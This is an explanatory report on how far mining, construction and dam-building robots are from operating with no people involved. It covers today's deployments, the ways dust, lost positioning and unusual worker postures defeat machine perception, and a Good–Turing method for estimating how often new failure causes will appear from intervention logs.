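# Limits of zero-human robotic operation on unstructured physical work sites

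## What zero-human operation means and how close today's sites come

Zero-human operation, in the strict sense, is work that a robot does with nobody aboard, in the work area, watching or on call. Mines, construction sites, farms and disaster sites now use machines that drive or dig by themselves, and mines use thousands of them. People still plan the work, free machines that get stuck, and do the refueling and repairs, although the companies that sell the machines often describe them as fully autonomous.

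An industrial robot in a factory usually works in a cell, a fenced space with a flat floor and steady light where parts arrive in the same position every time. If someone opens the gate, the robot stops. Engineers have removed most of the surprises before the robot starts. An unstructured work site is one that nobody arranged for a robot and where the layout, ground, objects and people change during the work. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* (2026), which announces a partnership between two robotics companies, lists shifting terrain, changing layouts and active human workflows as the features that have kept robots off building sites.

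Some work sites are much more unstructured than others. The consultancy Arthur D Little interviewed more than 30 industry and technology experts about driverless off-road machines. In *Construction set to miss out on automated future*, its partner Alexander Krug told Cousins that the machines running without drivers were in use for most of the day, in a closed-off area, on one simple job. A typical construction machine, he said, does several jobs, stands idle much of the time and moves from place to place. The study is some years old, from when such vehicles numbered in the hundreds, but Krug's description still predicts fairly well which of today's sites come closest to zero-human operation.

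### Four steps and seven jobs

It helps to take the removal of people one step at a time.

"Nobody aboard" means that the machine has an empty cab or no cab. Software may control its movements, or a person may control them from a distance, which is called teleoperation.

"Nobody in the work area" means that surveyors, fitters and truck drivers must also be out of the machine's reach. Sites usually arrange this with an exclusion zone, which people may not enter while autonomous machines are active in it.

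Operating without continuous monitoring means that no one is assigned to follow the work, on a screen or from the edge of the pit. The machine then has to detect its own problems and bring itself to a safe stop, known in standards as a minimal risk condition, which is the lowest-risk state it can reach when it cannot continue.

The hardest form of zero-human operation to reach is having nobody on call, which means that no person stands ready for an intervention. An intervention is any occasion when someone must advise a machine, take it over, stop it or physically recover it. The lightest kind is remote assistance, in which a person at a distance responds to a machine's queries or gives it advice while the machine keeps control of its movements. Fleet operators track the supervision ratio, the number of machines for each person on duty to help them. Raising that ratio from five to fifty would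 save a great deal of labour, but it would not be zero-human operation because a person would still be on call.

Sites need not take these steps in this order. As the deployments below show, some sites clear everyone out of the work area but still have an operator steering by video, while others leave a machine largely to itself with crews walking nearby.

Operating a robot involves seven jobs besides driving: planning the task, preparing the site, watching, answering questions, recovering stuck machines, refuelling and repair. Company announcements mostly concern driving. The industry's own grading scale encourages this focus because, according to Cousins, it reserves the word "autonomous" for machines that need no local operator for most of their regular work. A machine that relies on a remote operator and a mechanic can still meet that definition. The equipment maker Sandvik, for example,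 offers "fully autonomous" surface drilling from a remote control room, where one operator supervises up to three rigs, according to the mining journalist Pitts.

### Haul trucks

Surface mines have by far the largest autonomous fleets. In April, the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu (2026) announced that it had commissioned its 1,000th autonomous ultra-class truck, the largest size. That total counts every truck put into service, so fewer may be working on a given day. The 1,000th truck carries 290 tonnes and works at Barrick's Nevada Gold Mines. Customers have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes with Komatsu's FrontRunner system since it went on sale in 2008. Komatsu is also adding autonomous water trucks, partly to reduce encounters with equipment that people still drive at these mines.

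Caterpillar's published counts are older and less precise. Construction Briefing's *Autonomous milestone for Caterpillar* reported the company's 2022 estimate of more than 550 trucks on three continents, and Caterpillar's *Milestone*, from the same year, said the fleet had grown 40% in two years. By September 2024 the company reported only "hundreds of trucks" at dozens of sites. Caterpillar's *Cat® MineStar™ Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024) reports 8.6 billion tonnes hauled, with no reported injuries from trucks running autonomously. The same release says the trucks slow down or stop when they meet staffed equipment and light vehicles, so the system is designed to operate with people in the work area. In March 2026 Caterpillar renewed its agreement for three mines of the Australian company Fortescue, which has used the system since 2012 (Caterpillar, 2026).

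The most detailed account of what a mine must change comes from Bagdad, a copper mine in Arizona with 33 autonomous Caterpillar trucks. According to Pitts, its owner Freeport-McMoRan began the conversion in 2023 and had all 33 running by August 2025, when seven staffed trucks were still working in a separate area and were due to leave service at the end of the year. Freeport widened the roads, upgraded the data network, built a command centre and set up an isolated zone to keep driverless and manually driven machines apart. It kept more than 200 haul truck drivers in other roles, with some now operating shovels and others supporting the autonomous system. Pitts describes Bagdad as the first major American mine to move to fully autonomous haulage. That is a fair description of the haulage, but people still work next to the trucks, in the shovels that load them.

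Chinese companies report the largest numbers, which are also the hardest to interpret. EACON sells an autonomy system for trucks of many makes. Its website, as cited by the trade magazine Skillings, reports more than 3,000 trucks delivered across more than 40 active projects as of August 2026. Delivered trucks do not necessarily run with empty cabs. At the Norton Gold Fields mine in Western Australia, six trucks with EACON's system have begun working the day shift without safety drivers. Another manufacturer, Tonly, has signed an agreement to supply 800 battery-electric autonomous trucks to a customer in Xinjiang, but according to Skillings they have not yet been commissioned. The Komatsu, EACON and Tonly figures therefore cannot be meaningfully added together.

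The Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, China, goes further than the other sites in one respect. Its 100 electric trucks have no cab, so nobody can climb in and drive one away when it stops. Each carries up to 90 tonnes, in temperatures down to minus 40 degrees Celsius. A station swaps the battery automatically in less than six minutes, replacing the work that refuelling crews do elsewhere. Pitts observes that a truck without a cab relies more on sensors, communications and procedures for remote intervention. This makes the people on call, if anything, more important at Yimin than at the other sites.

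Autonomous haulage is now spreading to smaller sites. At the Luck Stone quarry in Virginia, Caterpillar is automating four trucks that work ten hours a day. Caterpillar (2026) announced another quarry project in May 2026, for the lime producer Carmeuse on Drummond Island in Michigan. A large mine can spread the wages of a control room over more than 100 trucks working around the clock, but a quarry has far fewer trucks and needs a cheaper way to keep somebody on hand.

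### Excavators

A haul truck follows a road built for it by the mine, while an excavator stands on the ground it is digging up. Until recently, an excavator always had a person in the cab or close by. Bedrock Robotics, an American start-up founded in 2024 by former engineers of the robotaxi company Waymo, announced in November 2025 that its excavators had moved 65,000 cubic yards of earth on the site of a future factory. The excavators were supervised, and people drove the dump trucks they loaded.

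Bedrock Robotics took the operators out of its excavators in mid-August 2026. *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, a Texas earthwork site of several million cubic yards with Champion Site Prep, and a 1.2 million cubic yard job with Zachry Construction. The excavators do coarse early work, which Kevin Peterson, the company's chief technology officer, described as clearing, cut and fill (digging high ground away to build up low ground), preparation for foundations, and rough cuts ahead of more detailed work. As of October, the company had yet to try trenches, which have to follow an exact line and profile.

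A site manager sets the initial plan. From then on, a policy, the learned program that turns a robot's sensor data into actions, directs the digging. Bedrock trained the policy on tens of thousands of hours of field data and tested it on real sites and in simulation. Any developer who tests in simulation has to account for the reality gap, the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and on the real machine.

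Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, told Construction Dive that the machines "will only operate autonomously in conditions that have been approved" and that they stop when the system detects a fault. Engineers call these conditions an operational design domain, which covers the place, task, weather, light and traffic in which a machine may work by itself. Bedrock's appears to be fairly narrow, since Sofman mentioned night work as still to come. He did not explain who approves the conditions or on what evidence. The usual document for this is a safety case, a written, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

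Bedrock's excavators share the work area with people and other vehicles, and the company does not intend to clear it. Peterson described water trucks driving up to the machine, which has to react. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) adds that no physical barriers separate the excavators from the rest of the site. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the machine stops and stays still until the area is clear.

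The system checks whether it is making progress, Peterson said, and "it'll call home if it gets stuck", after which "there's a process for managing that". Bedrock also refers to a "person in the loop". So somebody is on call, and that person may well not need to watch all the time, though the company has not said so outright. Neither Oitzman nor Construction Dive reports how often the machines call for help, so it is hard to judge how independent they are. Peterson's description would fit an excavator that needs help once a month or one that needs it every twenty minutes. Many of the causes probably belong to the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common.

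*Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) reports that part of the $600 million the company raised in October 2026 will pay for field teams that keep the machines running. Installation also took more people than the announcements suggest. Bedrock advertises a kit that fits a contractor's existing excavator within a day, but in August it was deploying only new machines that it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected to be running on partners' equipment by the end of the year. *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Sofman aims to have a three-digit number of machines in commercial operation by 2027, and adds that such growth requires machines that can work without an autonomy engineer on site for every shift.

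### Dam building in Japan

Dam builders in Japan have instead kept few or no people near the machines, with a small crew working at screens. The contractor Kajima leads construction of the Naruse Dam in Akita prefecture. According to a visiting industry committee's account, *成瀬ダム堤体打設工事 現場見学会* (2023), the dam will be 114.5 metres high and contain 4.85 million cubic metres of material, on a site where snow can lie nearly three metres deep in winter. Most of the body consists of cemented sand and gravel. Trucks bring it, bulldozers spread it in layers and vibrating rollers compact it, over and over.

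In *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* (出石 and 浜本, 2024), Kajima engineers Yoichi Izushi and Kenichi Hamamoto describe the company's automation of this cycle as turning the site into a factory. Kajima's staff first split the work into single movements and arranged these into standard sequences. A scheduling program, adapted from those used in factories, then searches for the best order. It takes about ten minutes to produce a 12-hour plan for about 30 machines and 1,500 tasks. The control system sends instructions to the machines, which correct small errors themselves, such as a heap of material slightly out of place, and send back data on their progress.

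Since fiscal 2023, three controllers working in shifts around the clock have run 14 bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks at Naruse from a room in Odawara, 400 kilometres away according to BTW Media. BTW Media puts the fleet at 20 machines, and *A4CSEL*, the website of the builders, Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, mentions plans for 20 to 30. The figure of 14 comes from Kajima's engineers and is the safest one for how many machines the three people were running. In May 2023 the site placed 281,000 cubic metres, a Japanese record for one month.

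The controllers coordinate the machines as well as watching for alarms. In a site newsletter of the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, controller Hisashi Aoki compared the role to that of a conductor: when one machine finishes a task, the controller passes the next instruction to another. Shaping the slopes at the edge of each layer has not been automated because the work is irregular, so an operator in Odawara does it with a teleoperated excavator.

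Kajima Corporation's *CSGダムにおける自動ダンプトラックを用いた材料運搬システム* (2025), an entry for a construction machinery prize, reports that one controller runs up to seven automatic dump trucks where the conventional method needs 11 people. The system worked for three and a half months. Some of the ten-person saving comes from conveyor belts rather than the software, because the belts cover about 800 metres of the route at Naruse, while in the conventional method the trucks drive all the way to the mixing plant. The system did adapt to changes on the site, computing new routes as the unloading point moved. It also kept the trucks on course under the loading hoppers, where satellite positioning is poor.

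Far fewer machines run automatically on projects other than dams. On an earthworks project north of Sendai in 2023, one subcontractor employee, also in Odawara, directed an automatic bulldozer and an automatic roller together with four dump trucks that had human drivers.

Kajima's competitor Taisei has gone further in removing people from the work area. At the Nanma Dam, tracked trucks had to climb 20 metres by switchbacks on a strip as little as five metres wide. Taisei Corporation's *施工サイクルのデジタル統合によるダム工事完全無人化施工の実現* (2026) describes loading, hauling and spreading there as "completely unmanned", with people and machines physically separated. That description is accurate for the work area, but an operator still controls the excavator remotely.

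The table compares the best-documented deployments on the four steps. "Not stated" means that the published accounts do not cover the point, which is common for the steps that matter most.

| Deployment | Nobody aboard | Nobody in the work area | Nobody watching continuously | Nobody on call | Jobs that people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu haul trucks, 1,000 commissioned by April 2026 | Yes | No, people drive other equipment on the mines | Not stated | Not stated | Driving other vehicles, technical support |
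| Bagdad mine, 33 Caterpillar trucks, 2025 | Yes | No, shovel operators load the trucks | No, a command centre monitors them | No | Planning, road building, loading, system support, repair |
| Yimin mine, 100 trucks | Yes, the trucks have no cab | Not stated | Not stated | No, remote intervention remains | Recovery and repair; battery changes are automatic |
| Bedrock excavators, three sites, August 2026 | Yes | No, crews and vehicles work nearby | Not stated; the machine monitors itself | No, it calls for help | Planning, organising access, answering calls, servicing |
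| Naruse Dam, 14 machines, from 2023 | Yes | Not stated; the controllers are off site | No, three controllers | No | Planning, control, slope shaping by teleoperation |
| Nanma Dam, fill work | Yes | Yes | No, a remote operator runs the excavator | No | Planning, loading by remote control |

### Where the builders and the sceptics disagree

Bedrock regards operator-free digging as a first step. In its August announcement, quoted in Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*, the company looks forward to "fleets that can self-orchestrate across machine types". Peterson envisions an excavator, a bulldozer, a truck and perhaps a grader working together. CapitalG, one of Bedrock's main investors, imagines a contractor specifying an outcome, such as ground ready for a foundation, and leaving the system to organise the machines.

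Troy Dahlin, a vice president at the surveying equipment maker Leica Geosystems, expects much less. In Construction Equipment's *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?* Dahlin estimates that perhaps 5 percent of the jobsite is autonomous today, calls 40 to 50 percent a good goal for the next ten years, and doubts that a site will ever reach 100 percent. Dahlin gives no method for the 5 percent figure, so it is best read as an experienced person's guess. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the question, since Bedrock sells autonomy and Leica sells instruments and data to contractors who still employ operators.

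Excavators now do paid work with empty cabs, so some earlier scepticism was too strong. Krug saw a near-term role for autonomous machines only in niches such as haulage. Krug also expected the vast majority of construction machines to need a human operator for most functions for another 10 to 15 years, which may still turn out right for the majority.

The two camps are to some extent talking about different jobs. A self-organising fleet would take over coordination, which is Aoki's work at Naruse, and the scheduling program there already does a good part of it. The fleet would not by itself refuel a bulldozer or pull one out of the mud, and even in CapitalG's vision a person decides what to build. Dahlin's case is about judgement on the ground, for example in compaction. Operators still combine instrument readings with years of experience of different soils and weather to decide whether the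 ground is dense enough, and Dahlin calls the result "more of an educated guess". The automatic rollers at Naruse avoid much of this difficulty because their material comes from a single plant and is laid in planned layers. A contractor on an ordinary site has to work with the soil already there, however wet or dry it is.

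## How changing ground, weather and work plans defeat a robot's picture of the site

An autonomous machine repeats a loop many times a second. Its sensors collect data, software estimates where the machine is and interprets what surrounds it, a planner chooses the next movement, and motors or hydraulics carry it out. An error at one stage affects the stages after it, so a machine that places itself a metre too far left will also dump its load a metre too far left. Engineers can tune the loop once for a factory cell, where conditions are steady, but on an unstructured work site the ground, the weather and other people's work disturb every stage.

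*Robotics Under Construction* (Uchiito, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Komatsu and EARTHBRAIN in Japan automated hauling with a crawler carrier, a small dump truck on tracks. It is a useful example because its developers have been open about what it cannot do. The carrier is six metres long and has a top speed of 10 kilometres an hour. People use an app to choose the vehicle and the zones where it may drive. A fleet management program then works out a route, and the carrier follows it using satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Near the end of each stretch, the controller slows the carrier to keep it within 50 centimetres of its target. This is the only accuracy figure the paper gives for the driving, and it seems to be more a design requirement than a test result, since the paper reports neither the number of trips nor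 the spread of the errors.

This version of the carrier cannot detect obstacles, because its engineers left out the necessary sensors to get it onto sites sooner. Instead, people and machines on the site carry satellite receivers, and the fleet program pauses the carrier when one of them enters the carrier's zone. Most of the people also have a remote stop button. If a connected device loses its connection, the carrier stops. It can resume after a brief loss, but a hardware fault or positioning error requires a system restart. Because the system depends on receivers, the carrier's picture of the site leaves out visitors without one and new heaps of soil.

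For later versions, the engineers tested a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The trials showed how much harder the job becomes when a machine has to perceive the site for itself.

### Dust, mud and darkness

Dust clouds appeared as solid objects in the lidar map, even though the software filtered out stray points. A machine using that map might well brake for dust. There was also no good place to put the sensors. Sensors mounted high on the machine leave blind spots around it. Sensors mounted low collect mud, so a person has to work beside the machine to clean them frequently. At a middle height, moving parts such as an excavator's arm block the view. Uchiito and colleagues also list fog, rain, snow and harsh sunlight as problems, though they did not measure the effect of any of them.

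*AegisBench* (2026) measures how darkness affects software that detects people in images from search-and-rescue aircraft. In clear conditions, every model found more than 74 percent of the people. When the testers cut the exposure by 4.5 photographic stops, to less than a twentieth of the light, every model found nobody. An operator would have had no warning, because a picture with no detections looks the same whether the ground is empty or the software has stopped working. *AegisBench* therefore calls for developers to report separate results for night, smoke, dust, flood water and rain. Separate reporting seems a reasonable minimum for machines on the ground too.

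### Losing position beside walls and in pits

Most autonomous construction machines rely on real-time kinematic (RTK) satellite positioning, in which a receiver corrects its position with data from a fixed station nearby. RTK is accurate to a few centimetres under open sky, but walls, trees and steelwork block or reflect the signals. A crane can do the same in a spot where reception was good the day before.

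Zhang, Ress and colleagues (2026) measured positioning errors in Stuttgart for *An RTK-SLAM Dataset for Absolute Accuracy Evaluation in GNSS-Degraded Environments*. They carried a handheld receiver through a park and a large construction hall and compared its readings with points they had surveyed to within a centimetre. Satellite positioning alone was off by several metres near building facades and trees. Where buildings or a tunnel cut off the signal, the error reached 10 to 40 metres, which is enough to mistake one haul road for another.

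Adding lidar and inertial sensors reduced the errors to decimetres, even inside the hall. But the smallest errors came from processing each recording afterwards, when the software could use data from before and after an outage. A moving machine has only the data collected so far. With that limit, one lidar-aided system had average errors of 15 to 44 centimetres, and another had errors of up to 4 metres.

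Regaining the signal can also cause problems. *Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy* (2026) describes a vessel passing under a bridge, whose estimated position jumped by more than a metre when full accuracy returned. A controller that treated such a jump as real movement would steer to correct a deviation that had not happened.

Lidar also needs something distinctive to measure, and in an open-pit mine there may be nothing but soil in every direction. *Holistic Fusion* (2025) describes a walking excavator that lost satellite positioning and usable lidar geometry at once in a corridor between two industrial buildings in Switzerland. The excavator still completed its mission because its software also tracked features in an image made from the lidar data.

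The remaining method is to count the turns of the tracks, which gives wrong positions whenever they slip. Sawafuji, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Self-Localization Using Internal Sensors for Automating Bulldozers*, recorded about 13 hours of a Komatsu bulldozer driving, digging and climbing on several types of soil. Across ten test runs, position estimates from the tracks alone were wrong by 8.1 metres on average. A learned model that also used engine, blade and hydraulic data reduced this to half a metre. It works because hydraulic pressure reflects the load on the tracks, which rises just before they slip and falls once they do. However, most of the recordings lasted between half a minute and three minutes, and errors of this kind grow with time.

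### Maps that the work makes obsolete

Even a machine that knows its position needs a map of its surroundings. The carrier team's map included safety cones, survey equipment and drones that would soon be elsewhere, and a pile of dirt that the next machine was likely to reshape. Uchiito and colleagues expect that some sites will need a new map every hour, and note that a heavy vehicle can change the ground enough to make its own map wrong.

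Classifying an object correctly is not enough to decide how to respond to it. A puddle may be passable on one site and dangerous on another, and a heap that blocks the way in the morning may be part of the haul road by evening. The team's camera software often reported obstacles that were not there, partly because "obstacle" covers so many things. Of two lidar programs for telling ground from everything else, the more accurate one ran too slowly on the kind of computer a vehicle can carry.

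### Workers who do not look like pedestrians

The carrier's tags remove the need to recognise people, but they must report positions accurately. In a test with a robot and a pedestrian, *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026) found that satellite positions were steady but well away from the person's true position. It describes satellite positioning as unsuitable for safety-critical use and less accurate near buildings and under roofs. A machine on a busy site therefore also needs to detect people with its own sensors.

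Construction workers spend much of the day in postures that are rare in street photographs. Gritt Robotics runs robots on solar-farm construction sites, where crews work beneath the panels. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) reports that kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up only about 2 percent of the examples in the company's filtered image library. The filter probably removed many other examples of these postures, because it rejects people whose joints the software cannot place with confidence.

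The same researchers then rendered 200 construction scenes twice, once with the figures standing and once with them in postures from the library. Their detector found 54.6 percent of the standing figures, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the others. Most of the gap remained when the researchers matched the figures' heights in a smaller set of scenes, so the fact that crouching people take up less of the picture explains only part of it. The detector had learned from only 200 construction photographs, so a commercial system should do better overall. The drop is still worrying, because a kneeling worker is also slower to get out of the way.

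Detectors are also more likely to miss people who are partly hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in European street scenes and found that they missed people more often when the lower body was hidden than when the head or upper body was. On building sites, material piles and trench edges routinely hide people's legs.

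Reflective clothing helps human drivers see people, but some automatic braking systems may not brake for someone wearing it. In 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, drove three cars with automatic emergency braking at 25 miles an hour towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit track, and varied the dummy's clothes. According to AutoInformed's *High Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*, a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of all runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down.

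The strips in that test were on black clothes, whereas real work clothing is usually bright orange or yellow. AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested a full high-visibility outfit with four newer cars in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). By day the outfit did not make the cars' braking worse. At night a Honda Accord hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs when the dummy wore the outfit, and hit it in three of five when it wore ordinary clothes. A Toyota Camry avoided the dummy every time in either clothing, and a Chevrolet Malibu and a Tesla Model 3 did slightly better with the high-visibility outfit.

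These percentages do not apply to excavators and haul trucks, which travel at different speeds, often use lidar and run different software. But their detection systems can also miss a person whose clothing was designed for human eyes, and only a test of the particular system in the dark, with the real garments, will show whether it does. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports that lidar distance readings from the reflective strips on a worker's vest were often missing, although the robot could use the strips' brightness to find the person. Detectors that work well on roads may also fail on a work site. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026), models trained on driving data missed most of the people below the crane until the developers retrained them on views from above.

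### When an empty floor is off limits

A robot may need to stay off a floor even when its sensors are clean, its position is accurate and it correctly detects that the floor is flat and empty. A crew may have poured the concrete that morning, or may be about to lift steel overhead. Neither fact shows up as an obstacle, so a robot that avoids every object can still drive into wet concrete.

*CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem with documents that building sites already keep. The software takes room outlines from two-dimensional drawings and lines them up with the robot's own map of the walls. It adds a 3D map with labelled objects, so someone can ask for "the chair in office 1". It then reads the look-ahead schedule, the contractor's plan for the coming weeks, to find out what work is planned in each room and when.

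Each scheduled activity has either a hard zone, which the robot may not enter, or a soft zone, which it should avoid if it can. The planner treats hard zones as solid obstacles and counts each step through a soft zone as five steps. Before the planner runs, a language model compares the notes on each soft zone with four rules based on American safety regulations. The rules cover temporary structures such as scaffolding, unprotected edges, active work zones including overhead work, and unfinished surfaces such as fresh concrete. If the model gives a soft zone a hazard score of at least 0.7 out of 1, the zone becomes hard.

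The researchers tested CORNAV on data that a four-legged robot had recorded in an office and on three floors of an active construction site. They gave the full system and several reduced versions the same 54 requests:

| Version | Task success | Paths that stayed out of hard zones |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.2% | 100% |
| Without drawings | 13.0% | 98.1% |
| Without schedules | 72.2% | 53.7% |
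| Without the language model's safety check | 72.2% | 83.3% |
| Labelled 3D map alone | 7.4% | 42.6% |

The success rate mainly reflects whether the system picked the right target, so it stays the same without schedules. The drawings matter so much because the labelled map named only one of 30 rooms correctly. The full system was also cautious, returning a path for only 46.3 percent of requests.

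In another 89 trials the researchers repeated requests at different points in four weekly schedules. In 74 of them the planner found a path that avoided every hard zone. In the other 15 it correctly reported that there was no permitted path, six times because the destination was in a hard zone and nine times because the robot started in one. When the robot starts in a hard zone, the planner is right to refuse a path, but the robot is then left standing where the crew is about to work, and somebody has to fetch it. Soft zones gave limited protection, because in the office and on two of the construction floors the robot had no way around them and crossed them every time.

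In a small test of the safety check, the researchers labelled four dangerous zones as soft. The language model upgraded all four and left four harmless ones alone. The notes for the dangerous zones described the hazards accurately. The check would not catch a hazard that nobody had written down, or a concrete pour that had slipped by three hours without anyone updating the spreadsheet. In 12 live runs, the four-legged robot and a humanoid reached their destinations, or stayed put when the schedule ruled out a path.

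Schedules cannot cover dangers that depend on where things are at a given moment. A worker and a hanging load are both normal sights, but the worker is in danger when under the load. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026) presents 55 short synthetic videos of this situation, which had to be checked and labelled by hand. Current models struggle with such relations. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines false alarms by pasting the same worker into a scene either close to an excavator or far from it. As its title suggests, models that interpret images and text tend to react to the worker and the excavator appearing together, even when they are a safe distance apart.

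### Soil, and what lies under it

The last stage of the loop is movement. Cameras and lidar measure the surface of the ground, but the machine has to push on the soil to determine how much weight it will bear or how hard it will resist a blade. The pressure sensors on Komatsu's bulldozer provide some information through contact, but they register a slip as it happens, which is late for a loaded vehicle on a slope. Trucks have slid on wet mine roads. Soil is also one of the hardest materials to simulate.

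Uchiito and colleagues found that the right control settings depended on the load, the soil, the weather and perhaps how temperature changes the hydraulic fluid. The carrier cannot directly measure the angle between its upper and lower body, and sometimes it cannot weigh its load. An experienced driver feels these things through the seat and slows down.

Buried pipes and cables are a harder case because contact with one is itself an accident. Before a machine comes near, contractors look for them with detectors, hand-dug trial holes and old drawings, which are often wrong or incomplete. An autonomous excavator can follow a no-dig zone as reliably as CORNAV follows a hard zone, but only around pipes and cables that someone has already found.

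### Making the site more regular

Builders of autonomous machines can reduce these problems by changing the site. Graded roads reduce slipping, base stations improve positioning, and fences keep people away. The Bagdad mine and the Naruse Dam both use this approach. Bedrock's excavators gain a similar advantage by working early, when a site has few structures and few trades.

Positioning corrections from a base station usually reach a machine over a mobile network, which is often unreliable in the mountains. *Automatic Operation of an Articulated Dump Truck* (2025) replaces the base station with a correction service from Japanese satellites. With four receivers on the truck, this service matched the accuracy of the usual method, though the truck still needs a clear view of the sky.

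The main burdens of converting a site for robots are the time it takes and the rules everyone has to follow. Bagdad's conversion took roughly two years. A mine can recover that effort over decades, but many building projects would be finished before the conversion was. Tags, fences and closed zones also slow down the people who still have to work there. CORNAV avoids rebuilding the site, but it requires a schedule accurate to the hour, which people have to maintain.

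A site also becomes less regular as a building goes up. Walls and roofs block satellite signals, and electricians, plumbers and plasterers share rooms that their work changes every day. Refurbishment starts with walls whose contents nobody knows for certain, and at a disaster site there is no time to prepare the ground. A contractor can grade a road in advance, but can't prepare for an unexpected pipe where a duct was meant to go. People handle these conditions by improvising. Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026), in *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, reviewed 214 papers on construction robots and found that improvisation remains mostly human. According to earlier research they cite, when something disrupts the work, the foreperson usually thinks up a new plan and the crew carries it out.

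## Rare situations and why more operating hours do not exhaust them

A robot's developers could probably teach it within weeks to handle an unexpected pipe behind a wall, but the next surprise will be something else. Companies that build autonomous machines tend to respond that as a fleet accumulates operating hours, it encounters more of these situations, and eventually little should be new to it. How soon that happens depends on how many kinds of rare situation a site can produce, which is different from how often something unusual occurs.

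### Counting what a fleet has not yet met

Suppose that situations of type i turn up at random, at an average rate of λᵢ per hour. The chance that type i has still not turned up after T hours is exp(−λᵢ·T), where exp is the exponential function. Only a type that has not turned up yet can be new, so each type contributes its rate multiplied by that chance. Adding up all the types gives the rate at which the fleet meets something for the first time:

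novelty rate after T hours = Σ λᵢ · exp(−λᵢ · T)

At each of two hypothetical sites, something unusual happens once every ten hours on average. The first site has ten types of unusual situation, and each occurs on average once every 100 hours. The second has a thousand types, and each occurs on average once every 10,000 hours. The two sites would look the same to an observer on the first day.

| Hours worked so far | Ten types: a new one about every | A thousand types: a new one about every |
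|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 | 27 hours | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 220,000 hours | 11 hours |
| 10,000 | practically never | 27 hours |
| 100,000 | practically never | 220,000 hours |

After 10,000 hours, each of the ten types has a probability of exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, of still being unseen. For each of the thousand types, the probability is exp(−1), or about 0.37. About 370 of them are therefore still unseen, and the fleet still meets a new one about every 27 hours.

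The bottom row supports relying on operating hours. Running around the clock, one machine would need more than 11 years to work 100,000 hours, but 100 trucks would need only six weeks. A large mine can therefore work through a long list of rare situations if the list does not change, all the trucks share it, and the developers fix each problem the first time it appears.

Real lists probably include more than one level of rarity, though. If the second site had 10,000 more types of event, each occurring once in 100,000 hours, the total rate would only double, to one unusual event every five hours. But after 100,000 hours the fleet would still meet a new type about every 27 hours, the same rate as after 10,000 hours with the shorter list.

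### Estimating the tail from an intervention log

Nobody knows how often each type of event occurs on a real site. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way around this kind of problem during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events seen. If many types have been seen only once, there are probably many more that have not been seen at all.

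In T hours, the expected number of types seen exactly once is Σ λᵢ·T·exp(−λᵢ·T), which is T times the novelty rate in the formula above. We can therefore estimate the novelty rate without knowing any λᵢ by dividing the number of types seen once by the hours worked. On the site with a thousand types, 10,000 hours would produce about 1,000 events, and about 368 types would have appeared once. The estimate is then 0.037 new types per hour, or one every 27 hours, which matches the table.

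A team running autonomous machines could use its log of interventions to estimate how often new causes will appear. Each entry needs the time, the site, the software version and a plain description of the cause. The team groups the entries by cause and counts the causes that came up only once. Suppose 5,000 hours of work brought 400 interventions with 60 different causes, 30 of which came up once. About 7.5 percent of future interventions should then have a cause the team has never seen (30 divided by 400), and a new cause should appear about every 167 hours (5,000 divided by 30). These estimates are approximate, because chance alone could easily have moved the count of 30 up or down by five or six.

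Deciding what counts as the same cause is the difficult part. A team that files every stuck machine under "soft ground" will have few causes and a reassuring estimate. One workable rule is to group two entries only if the same fix would have prevented both. Two people can then sort the log separately to see whether they agree.

Several other things can mislead the team. A wet week may bring 20 interventions that are really one event. The log omits machine errors that nobody noticed. A scraped mudguard counts as much as a ruptured gas main. If no cause has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero. That is too optimistic, because a cause that occurs once in a million hours would not appear in a log of this length.

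The estimate also assumes that future work resembles past work. Before moving its machines to a new site, a team can check this by calculating, for each site in the log, the share of causes that appear at no other site. That share is a better guide to the first weeks at the new site than the overall estimate.

### Why work sites have longer tails

Hours worked at one site provide no exposure to situations that never occur there. An excavator that has dug sand for 20,000 hours starts its first job in wet clay under a power line with zero hours logged in the situations that clay and power lines can cause. This problem is greater for an excavator on building contracts, which moves every few months and meets different soil, subcontractors and neighbours each time, than for a haul truck, which can spend its working life at one mine.

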